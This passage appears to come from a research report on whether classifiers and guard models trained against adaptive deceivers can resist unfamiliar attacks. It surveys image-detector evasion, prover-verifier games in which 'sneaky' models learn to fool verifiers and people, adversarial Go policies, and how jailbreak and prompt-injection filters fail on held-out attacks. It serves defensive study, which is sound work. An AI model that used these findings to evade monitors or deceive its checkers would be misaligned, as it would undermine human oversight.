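If training against one attack is too narrow, a classifier can be trained against several. In the last row of Kang and colleagues' table, however, adding L∞ to L2 training doubled the computation and gained only 0.2 points. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, looked for the reason and proved that defences against different attacks conflict in some simple problems.

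The example has two classes of input. Each input has one strong feature, worth +1 or −1, which usually indicates the correct class. It also has many weak, very noisy features, say 10,000, which each average only +0.02 or −0.02, depending on the class. One weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sum of all 10,000 averages +200 or −200, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time.

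An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.04 can move every weak feature from an average of +0.02 to −0.02, which reverses their sum but barely changes the strong feature. An attacker with an L1 limit of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak features by only 2 out of 200. Relying on either kind of feature therefore leaves a classifier open to one of the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this problem can average better than guessing (50%) across the two attacks. The recruiter's filter could face a similar trade-off. If it relies on a single certificate, one good forgery defeats it, and if it adds up hundreds of small impressions of tone, a candidate can defeat it by polishing every sentence a little.

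Results on real images are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one classifier to resist L∞ attacks and another to resist L1 attacks. Against the attacks they were trained on, the first was right 71.0% of the time and the second 66.2%. They then trained a single classifier on whichever attack was worse for each picture. When the attacker could choose between the two attacks, this classifier was right 61.1% of the time. Matching both specialists would have given it at most 66.2%. The L∞ specialist was right only 16.4% of the time in the same test. For attacks that the developer already knows about, joint training is therefore well worth the 5 to 10 points of accuracy it usually loses.

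Training against attacks under three limits at once was much less successful on handwritten digits, where accuracy was only about 50%. This was partly because of *gradient masking*. The training attacks look for damaging changes by following the slope of the classifier's error, and that error had become flat where two of the attacks looked for a slope. Those two attacks then failed in training, even though many damaging changes still existed and attacks that don't need a slope found them. A sceptical filter could similarly do well in training by becoming hard for its deceiver to learn from, while remaining easy for other people to fool.

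An attacker can also mix families. Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with weaker pixel noise, so that together they used the full amount of change allowed for a single attack. Against a classifier trained on both rotation and noise, the mixture lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits. Mixing L∞ with L1 changes did little extra harm. Training on every family therefore doesn't guarantee protection against their combinations, and a manipulative message can easily combine a false context with an emotional appeal.

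Xie, He and Fang (2026) still found the conflict in June 2026, when they compared defences on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100 in *TaFD*. One existing method for joint training kept 25.5% accuracy under an L∞ attack, as good as training on that attack alone, but only 2.9% under an attack that shifts colours. Another kept 30.3% under the colour attack but only 4.7% under the L∞ attack.

Xie and colleagues give a geometric reason. Suppose the evidence for a class has a colour component of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a component unrelated to colour of length 4, so that its total length is 5. A classifier that has to ignore colour can use only the second component, and must respond to it 5/4 times as strongly to reach the same confidence, which makes the classifier 25% more sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

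The paper's own method avoids some of the conflict by predicting which type of attack altered a picture and sending the picture to a part of the network specialised for that type. It classified 13.6% of pictures correctly under the L∞ attack and 37.4% under the colour attack, which is a better balance than the alternatives but still wrong on most attacked pictures. The main comparison uses attacks that were in training. A picture altered by a new kind of attack would go to whichever part seemed the closest match, which might not help.

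### A limit based on what people notice

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) instead trained against one very broad family of image changes, which includes any change that a person would hardly notice, whether it affects colour, shape or individual pixels. They couldn't ask a person about every training image, so they estimated how different two images look by passing both through a neural network and measuring the distance between its internal activations.

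They checked this estimate by showing people an original picture and an altered one in turn and asking whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the estimate correlated strongly with how often people noticed a difference (r = 0.94). This check matters because the training can only be as good as its measure of similarity.

They then tested the method, *perceptual adversarial training*, on five attacks it had not used in training: L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. A picture counted as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the classifier with perceptual training got 32.5% of pictures right, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. On unaltered pictures, it was right about 73% of the time, compared with 75% for L2 training and 89% for ordinary training.

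On CIFAR-10, one version scored 27.8% on the test attacks, compared with 21.4% for a classifier trained directly on them, and took a quarter of the training time. But it was much less accurate on unaltered pictures (71.6% compared with 84.0%). A second version had nearly the same accuracy on unaltered pictures as the classifier trained on the attacks. It scored 21.9% on the attacks, about the same as that classifier, without having been trained on them.

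This is the best evidence from images that training can protect against attacks it didn't include. The protection was possible because the five new attacks produced altered images at similar perceptual distances from the originals, mostly within the range that training had covered, so the classifier didn't have to extrapolate very far. Their L2 distances varied so much that an L2 limit wide enough for all five attacks would have been too wide to train with. Davidson's plan for keeping a detector ahead relies on the same kind of broad coverage.

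The training also covered perceptually small changes poorly. When Laidlaw and colleagues searched for these changes more thoroughly than they had in training, accuracy on the ImageNet classes fell to 2.4%. Some attacks exceed the limit on perceptual size, such as a conspicuous sticker that doesn't change what the picture shows.

### Larger models and generated data

Five attacks are a small sample of what an attacker might try. In a 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark to 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and chose eight for the main test. Developers are not allowed to train on those eight, and the attacker has full access to the classifier. The table gives average ImageNet accuracy across the eight attacks, and accuracy on two of them separately. The "Kaleidoscope" attack lays coloured polygons over the picture.

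| Classifier | Unaltered images | Average of eight attacks | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training | 76.8% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

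L2 training raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common older design, from 0% to almost 40% against the JPEG attack, but had almost no effect against Kaleidoscope. The average of 13.9% doesn't show this difference, so tests of a filter trained to expect deception should report results for each attack family separately.

DINOv2, which was pretrained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, scored highest. It did far better than the adversarially trained classifiers on Kaleidoscope but worse than some of them on JPEG, so pretraining and adversarial training may protect against different attacks. The models also differ in size and design, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference in scores comes from training.

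The ConvNeXt family of models allows a cleaner comparison. In its second version, accuracy under the eight attacks rose from 9.8% with about 29 million parameters to 19.1% with 198 million. The first version, which lacked self-supervised pretraining and one new type of layer, rose from 5.1% to 10.6% over almost the same range of sizes. Size and pretraining both seem to help, although even the best of these models misclassified about four in five attacked pictures. More data alone had a smaller effect in Kang and colleagues' earlier tests, where pretraining a large classifier on roughly a billion images raised its average score from 13.4 to 19.0.

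Developers can also generate training pictures. Kaufmann and colleagues compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with others trained on a version a thousand times larger, made by an image generator. Average accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose from 45.8% to 51.2% with L2 training and from 41.5% to 51.5% with L∞ training. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, which is unusual for a defence. However, the classifiers with generated data also trained with limits half as large, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

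Combining methods improved results further. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, which mixes training pictures with complex patterns, raised the score of L∞ training from 37.3% to 45.1%. On 100 ImageNet classes, perceptual training scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best training with an ordinary limit. Adding Dai and colleagues' variation penalty to perceptual training raised its score to 29.5%.

These figures date from 2023, and newer vision models may well do better. By then, scale and generated data had made classifiers partly resistant to unfamiliar attacks, where earlier ones had failed almost completely. DINOv2 achieved this without adversarial training. But no classifier was yet reliable against an unfamiliar attack, and in 2025 Dai and colleagues still described robustness across different attacks as low.

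### Ten detectors of adversarial images

The closest precedent for a separate filter is a detector that inspects each image and rejects tampered ones. By 2017 several groups had turned to detectors because they couldn't get classifiers to label adversarial images correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them.

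The tests covered three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows everything about it, and the third knows how the developers trained it but has no access to the finished version. Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their developers believed, even against the first attacker. Against the second, five added no protection, three added a little, and the remaining two helped only on simple images.

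Two of the detectors closely resembled a sceptical filter. Their developers had attacked a classifier, then trained a network to tell the altered pictures from the originals. On handwritten digits, both detectors caught at least 98% of attacks on pictures that were not in their training data, provided the attacker was unaware of them. An attacker who knew about them succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than the unaware attacker's.

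Hiding the detector from the attacker hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner gave the third attacker half of the training data so that he could build his own detector to practise on. His attacks then succeeded 98% of the time against each of the two detectors.

Both detectors also did poorly on colour photographs. To catch 70% of attacks from an unaware attacker, they had to reject 40% of harmless pictures. At that rate, the service with a million messages a day would block about 400,000 harmless ones.

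Another detector relied on a quirk of its data. Pictures of handwritten digits nearly always have a blank border, and the attacks left faint marks there. The detector used a statistical summary that picked up those marks, so it worked well until the attacker stopped changing the border. On colour photographs, which have no such border, the same method found no difference between attacked and natural pictures. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors of hijacked AI agents later failed in a similar way because they relied on phrases found only in one benchmark.

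Many of these problems had gone unnoticed because the detectors were tested on weak attacks. One detector, which read the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of attacks made with two simple methods. Against a stronger method, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of natural pictures.

Even a tester who tries to evade a detector can stop too early. One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested measured how much a classifier's answer varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. Their first attempt to evade it failed. It still caught 60% of their attacks, and would have looked fairly secure if they had published then. They beat it only after changing what the attack optimised.

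They recommend their procedure as the minimum for any new defence. A developer should first try a strong attack that ignores the detector, then one designed to evade it. If the second attack works, the developer should test whether it still works without access to the finished detector. Tests on handwritten digits alone are not enough. Tramèr later proved that detecting small alterations is nearly as hard as resisting them, which suggests that the failures weren't just bad luck.

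The two detectors most similar to an AI filter were trained on attacks made in advance, with no opponent adapting to them. Their failure shows that a filter can catch 98% of new examples of a familiar attack and still offer almost no protection against someone who sets out to evade it. It doesn't show that a filter trained in a loop with an adapting opponent would also fail.

### From images to messages

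A perturbation limit gives image researchers reliable labels for their adversarial examples, which designers of sceptical filters lack. Every adversarial image starts as an ordinary picture with a known label. If the change is small enough, a picture of a swan still shows a swan, so the original label stays correct without anyone having to relabel it. The limit also defines exactly which attacks the training is meant to cover.

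A deceiver can write any message, of any length, without starting from an honest one. Even if it does alter an honest message, the number of words changed is a poor guide to whether the result misleads, because adding "not" can make a sentence false and a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish their limit from an unrestricted threat model, which includes any image that people label one way and the classifier another. Deceptive messages are closer to the unrestricted case, and in one respect worse, because a good deception also fools the people who would label it.

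Perceptual training would be difficult to adapt to a deception filter, though the researchers who developed it suggest that it could extend to text. It worked because they could measure an attack by its effect on a viewer and check the measure against people's judgements in a few seconds per picture. A filter for messages would need a measure of how much a text misleads its reader. Like training labels, such a measure is far easier to get for an AI agent's actions than for a person's beliefs.

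The general warning from these experiments applies to message filters more readily than the measured error rates do. Image classifiers did badly against unfamiliar attacks even when those attacks were kept within fairly tight limits, and someone writing deceptive messages has far more freedom. But in most of these experiments the attackers had complete access to the classifier and could use its error to guide gradual changes to pixel values. Words change in discrete steps, and an outsider may be able to send only a few messages before someone notices. A message filter can also check outside evidence, such as the university's register, whereas an image classifier has only the altered pixels.

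## Experiments that train a checker against a deceiver

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a text classifier against people who adapted their attempts to deceive it. Carlini and Wagner's image detectors had not been trained against an opponent who adapted.

### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and to block the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character. The stories came from a fan-fiction archive, and a language model wrote the proposed sentences. The classifier checks a model's output rather than an incoming message, but its training loop is much like that of a sceptical filter. The researchers chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training, so contractors could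 supply the labels.

The attacks came in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but got past the classifier. In the second, GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far. They removed an equal number of ordinary examples, so any improvement had to come from the kind of examples and not the quantity. They also tried to train a language model as the attacker, without success.

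The researchers measured progress by how long it took to find a new attack. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the sample was small and the true second figure could be anywhere from about 31 to 67. Tool-assisted attacks also took longer to find against classifiers trained only on handwritten and paraphrased attacks. Training on attacks written one way therefore gave some protection against attacks written another way, though every attack had the same aim of slipping an injury into a story.

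The contractors could still fool the final classifier, but their successes were usually less blatant. The worst sampled passage that fooled the original classifier mentioned that a character had only one hand left. The worst that fooled the final one had a character meet her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he had died. This comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. When the researchers tried their own attacks, they found passages with direct injuries that the classifiers missed, so the contractors' examples probably understate what a more inventive attacker could do.

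Ordinary testing revealed none of this. On about 100,000 new story passages, every version of the classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries. All of them used a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. That works for a story generator, which can write another sentence when one is blocked, but not for the recruiter's filter, because an honest candidate has only one career history to submit.

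### The prover-verifier game

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied a game in which the correct answers are known from the start, whereas people had to label every attack on the injury classifier. A prover sends a weaker verifier a message about a yes-or-no question, and the verifier then answers the question. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct.

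In the mathematical version, each player's penalty is −log of a probability. The verifier's penalty uses the probability it gave to the correct answer, and the prover's uses the probability the verifier gave to "yes". If the verifier is 90% sure of "yes" and "yes" is correct, both penalties are about 0.1. If "no" is correct, the prover's penalty is still about 0.1, but the verifier's is about 2.3. The prover is therefore an ally when the correct answer is "yes" and a deceiver when it is "no", and the verifier benefits from the prover's messages only by learning a check that false claims can't pass.

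The order of play matters. Anil and colleagues prove that if the prover must commit to a strategy before the verifier does, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier knows the question before it chooses a strategy, it can settle on the right answer and ignore the prover. But if the verifier commits first, the question comes afterwards, and a reliable protocol exists, then the equilibria are exactly the reliable protocols, in which a prover can establish every true claim and no false one. A deployed filter is similar to this last case, since attackers choose their messages after the developer has finalized the filter.

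The experiments used toy problems. In one, the verifier had to say whether a small picture contained a cross of a certain colour, but it could look at only part of the picture, and the prover told it where to look. High accuracy in training proves little, because the verifier may only have learned to spot a habit of that prover's. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it, then used an optimiser to search for messages that would fool it. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim, whereas one trained with a prover that always told the truth accepted them all.

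Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, scaled the game up to GPT-4-family models and school mathematics problems. One large model played both provers and had to convince the verifier in each role, with correct solutions when it was "helpful" and incorrect solutions when it was "sneaky". The verifier was a much smaller model that learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

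The prover's reward for a solution depends on how that solution's score compares with the average score of other solutions the prover wrote to the same problem in the same role. The table shows this rule with made-up scores.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect and convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
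| Unconvincing, correct or not | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, both roles aim first to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put being correct (or incorrect, for the sneaky role) ahead of being convincing, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without finding the mistake. A sceptical filter could fail in the same way if its deceiver wrote in a recognisable style.

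In each round, they trained a fresh verifier on a mixture of solutions from all earlier rounds, which guards against the forgetting seen in image generators. They then tested the verifiers against new sneaky provers that had taken no part in the training. Each prover used one of three reward rules, two of which the main training had not used.

These provers needed more and more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the new provers fooled any verifier after the initial one within 8,000 training steps. With a thousandth, two of the three kinds of prover kept finding exploits until round four. This is good evidence that a checker can resist deceivers it never trained with, at least for a while. But the new provers came from the same model family, and Kirchner and colleagues tested only one kind of problem.

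A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Poor training settings might explain this, but Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that a prover very similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes. Davidson hopes that an equally capable checker can keep up with a deceiver, but if this second explanation is right, the checker may fail when it resembles the deceiver closely enough to share its blind spots.

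The helpful prover in this game solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, because it had to write in a way the verifier could follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this by having one model solve the problem freely and a second translate the solution into a checkable form without changing the answer. In the recruiter example, candidates would write as they like and a separate program would collect the certificates.

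### Go programs that stayed beatable

The most discouraging results come from Go. The adversary that beat KataGo in FAR.AI's earlier experiments used the "cyclic" attack, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones that it wrongly judges safe until it is too late to save them. Human players can understand the trick and easily teach novices to defend against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) asked whether a very strong program could also learn to defend against it.

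Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already made the first, adding positions from the attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a winning strategy and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

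The first two repairs worked against the attacks they were meant to stop. KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary, and after the nine rounds the other program usually beat every earlier adversary if it could search a little before each move. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each finished program. The table gives the new adversaries' win rates and the number of positions the program searched per move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it searches about 64 or more positions per move.

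| Program | New adversary | Positions searched | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, continuing from round eight | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
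| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. It tricks KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it from recapturing. All the other adversaries in the table used variations on the ring. These variations look nearly the same to a person, but a program that had learned to handle one often could not defend against the next. Finding them also took fairly little computing power. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim, and the one that continued from round eight used 26%.

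This result counts against the expectation that scepticism will generalise, because Go should be easier than spotting manipulation. The rules settle who has won, so every training label is correct. An opponent can make only legal moves, and the program plays far better than any human. It also had nine rounds of practice against an opponent that adapted. It still failed to learn the general idea of a surrounded ring from many examples. A filter trained on hidden commands would have to generalise much further to catch forged approvals.

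The training did make some attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions but only 4% when it searched 4,096, and further training hardly helped. The original adversary had won 97% of games against an unrepaired KataGo that searched 4,096 positions. The adversary that continued from round eight did much better at high search, but it had also trained against the earlier versions of the program.

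Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. A developer who wants broad coverage has to repeat that search many times, whereas a real attacker needs to succeed only once. Tseng and colleagues did not test training against a varied population of opponents, which might find such attacks sooner.

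### Language-model guards and their attackers

Unlike a Go adversary, which can only make legal moves, an attacker on a language model can write anything. The closest test of the recruiter's problem is *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a guard model against an attacker that disguised harmful requests. The attacker kept a list of disguises, which grew from 50 to 200 during training, and chose and combined them according to how the guard responded. It also disguised harmless requests, so the guard could not do well by blocking everything that looked odd. Each disguised request kept the label of the original if another model judged its meaning unchanged.

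The researchers left whole families of attacks out of training. They then applied 30 disguises from these families to 100 harmful requests that were also new to the guard, and removed near duplicates of the training material. An early guard, saved when the attacker had 50 disguises, let through 54% of these attacks, and the final guard let through 26%.

A guard whose attacker used only its original 50 disguises ended at 49%. When the attacker added new disguises without taking account of the guard's responses, the figure was 38%, and when it also adapted to the guard, the figure was 26%. The wider range of attacks therefore seems to account for about 11 points of the drop from 49% to 26%, and adapting to the guard for about 12. This is the best direct evidence that training against a deceiver helps a filter catch unfamiliar families of attack.

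The evidence is also limited. One unfamiliar attack in four still got through, even though nobody revised the attacks after seeing the guard's verdicts. The guard was built from an existing model, Qwen3Guard, which may have been trained on similar attacks. The comparison also leaves out each version's false-positive rate. The final guard let through nearly all ordinary questions but blocked 20% of a set of harmless requests designed to trigger false alarms.

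In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the labels more reliable by working with code. Their attacker edits a program so that it does its assigned job and passes its tests but contains a hidden security weakness. A separate system then runs the code and tries to exploit the weakness. The attacker is rewarded only if the exploit works, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The attacker also writes harmless edits, so the checker can't succeed just by recognising the attacker's style.

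The table gives the checker's balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. The unseen applications were written in programming languages that the checker had not trained on.

| Training | New cases from the training application | Four unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Fixed set of security examples | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| One attacker and one checker | 81.0% | 61.4% |
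| Four attackers and four checkers | 87.0% | 64.8% |

Training against attackers helped in both columns, but only about a third of the improvement over the untrained model (8.9 of 25.6 points) carried over to the unseen applications. When the attacker stayed fixed, the checker reached only 60.8% on the unseen applications, so most of the advantage over ordinary training depended on the attacker adapting. A larger version, trained on more applications, found 23 of 172 publicly reported weaknesses in real software, compared with 10 after ordinary security training and 7 without security training. These tests cover new settings more than new kinds of deception, because Pahwa and colleagues fixed the list of weaknesses beforehand and their attacker learned only new ways to hide them.

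The same method produced a guard against jailbreaks. On prompts from outside its training data, it cut the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%, while WildGuard, a guard trained on a fixed dataset, cut it to 8.9%. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) describes another jointly trained guard, DuoGuard, which beat a larger guard on standard tests in four languages. Those tests used fixed prompts, so they don't measure how DuoGuard would do against a new attacker.

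### Chat models that defend themselves

Other researchers train the chat model itself to refuse, with no separate filter. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model alternates between attacker and defender. It became safer than a model trained only to defend against fixed attacks, and the improvement held against outside attack programs that revise their prompts. Its attacks were also more varied than those of an attacker trained alone. Training against a defender that keeps changing may therefore slow the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw, though it didn't prevent that loss in their experiments.

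The quality of the attacker also matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their defender did better on outside tests after training against an attacker with 14 billion parameters than against one with 7 billion. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which a small GPT-5-series model trained against several kinds of attacker. On held-out tests, the model improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker learned alongside it. Training against frozen attackers worked less well, even when they could test an attack on the defender and refine it.

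These gains show little about how well a defender would resist a persistent attacker it had not trained with. Qi and colleagues tested their attacker on four published chat models that two other groups had trained jointly with attackers of their own. The attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests when allowed up to 60 attempts at each. It needed fewer than three attempts on average against the weakest model and about 21 against the strongest.

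*FORK* (2026) saved every version of an attacker and a guard across rounds of training, then played them all against each other. After two updates of the guard, the average success rate across all the attackers had fallen from 51.0% to 32.7%. But each time the attacker trained again, its success rate against the latest guard rose by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The test used tasks from the training set, and only 65 of them, so each gain amounts to about one to three tasks. The gains are in the same direction as the results in Go but are far too small to be conclusive.

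### Access to the truth and freedom to deceive

The experiments differ in how the trainers knew what was true and in what the deceiver could do.

| Checker | Who or what settled the truth | What the deceiver could do | Result against new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury classifier | human labels | write any short story passage | took twice as long to fool |
| Cross-finding verifier | known answers | point to part of a picture | rejected nearly all false claims |
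| Mathematics verifier | known answers | write any solution to a set problem | the larger of two small verifiers held out for 8,000 steps |
| Repaired Go programs | the rules of Go | make any legal move | lost 42% to 78% of games at the highest search setting |
| Code checker | running the code | hide a listed weakness | 64.8% accuracy in unseen applications |
| Jailbreak guard | label of the original request | disguise a request | let through 26% from unseen families |

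Reliable labels are not enough, since the Go programs had perfect ones. Limiting what the deceiver can do may help, but it doesn't guarantee success. The verifier that looked for crosses did best, and its deceiver could do little except point to a place for the verifier to inspect.

Much of the contrast between mathematics and Go may come from how hard the testers tried. Kirchner and colleagues stopped after 8,000 steps, and a longer search might have found an exploit. In Go, one adversary trained for about 1,400 days of GPU time. The mathematics verifier's success therefore applies only to an attacker with a certain computing budget, just as the injury classifier's success applies only to contractors who had about an hour.

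Each new attack against the injury classifier and the mathematics verifiers was harder to find than the last. In Go, this depended on how much the program searched. When it searched 256 positions per move, the separately trained adversary was winning most of its games sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat an unrepaired KataGo, so nine rounds of training had done very little to make a new attack harder to find. With more search, the program became much harder for that adversary to beat. A filter that is given time to reason about each message may similarly benefit more from its training than one that must answer at once.

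Davidson proposed training a detector on messages meant to change a person's beliefs, but none of these experiments did so. The nearest evidence comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each mathematics solution. As training went on, the contractors became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. The sneaky-prover part of the study was a pilot with acknowledged design flaws. If the result holds, training against a small verifier also produced a deceiver that was better at fooling people.

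## Tests of prompt filters on attacks left out of training

Developers usually train a prompt filter on a fixed collection of attacks, with no deceiver involved. Such a filter's performance on attacks left out of its training is the baseline that a filter trained to expect deception has to beat. The attacks in these tests don't change in response to the filter, so passing the tests is easier than stopping a real attacker.

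### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails and tool results, and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless prompts included office emails from the company Enron and everyday questions to chatbots. Fomin's filters read a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. The main version multiplied these numbers by learned weights and added the results to get a score.

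In an ordinary test, the filter has already trained on other prompts from every dataset in the test. In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, the researcher trains the filter on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin first merged two datasets that were almost the same, which left 17 rounds.

The main measure is AUC (area under the curve), which Abbasi and colleagues also used to score their detectors. It is the chance that the filter rates a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so guessing scores 0.5. The filter built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 when datasets were left out of training. For filters built on three other models, AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

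Part of this drop may come from the way Fomin calculated the 0.912, which was by pooling scores from 17 separately trained filters. A score of 0.6 from one filter may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Accuracy on each dataset doesn't depend on comparing scores between filters, and the table gives it for the six datasets that came with an official test set.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
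|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

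The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the smallest gaps between them mean little. When the filter had not trained on Enron emails, which are harmless, it wrongly blocked about 17% of them, compared with under 1% in the ordinary test.

A left-out dataset may not test a filter on a new kind of attack, because the other datasets may contain similar attacks. Fomin therefore also left out whole categories. For plain harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents, it fell by only about one point, from 70.8% and 62.3% respectively. On average, a filter trained on two collections of hidden instructions was therefore hardly more accurate on the third than a filter trained on no hidden instructions.

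Scores on ordinary tests also did not predict which attacks a filter would miss. The filter built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in tool results, when that dataset was left out of its training. A filter built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them, although it had scored 0.998 on the ordinary test.

### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

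Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless prompts. A filter that can identify which of these eleven datasets a prompt came from can label the prompt correctly without having learned anything about attacks.

Suppose the developer of the recruiter's filter gets harmless CVs from real applicants and malicious ones from a security company that wrote them all in one template. The filter can do very well in an ordinary test by recognising the template. In use, it may pass a hidden command in a normal-looking CV and block an honest applicant who used the same template.

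Fomin showed that such a shortcut was available. A second classifier, trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations, was right 89.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% when it used features, which are patterns that another network had extracted from the activations to make them easier to interpret.

Fomin then checked how much each feature's weight depended on particular datasets by comparing its weight when the filter trained on all of them with its weight when one was left out. One influential feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost more than half of their weight in at least one round. The one-half cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give anything from 7 to 28 features.

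This does not prove that shortcuts caused the failures. When Fomin deleted the 14 features, AUC changed by 0.1 points because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that the 14 features explain the gap. A gap of 12.5 points also appeared on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, where recognising the dataset reveals much less about whether a prompt is an attack. Some attacks in a new dataset may be harder to detect, or too different from the training data for the filter to catch.

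Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. One trains the filter against a second model that predicts the dataset from the filter's internal representation, so the filter learns to discard information that identifies the dataset. This improved overall accuracy by 0.4 points, with much larger gains and losses on individual datasets. Several others changed how much each dataset or category counted in training, but none of those helped. The best of the seven removed dataset-dependent features from a filter built on Google's Gemma-3-27B and gained 0.7 points.

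The most informative failed remedy was removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, with a rise of 21.4 points on a dataset of malicious emails and a fall of 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so a developer can't simply remove the first and keep the second. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and a better method may exist.

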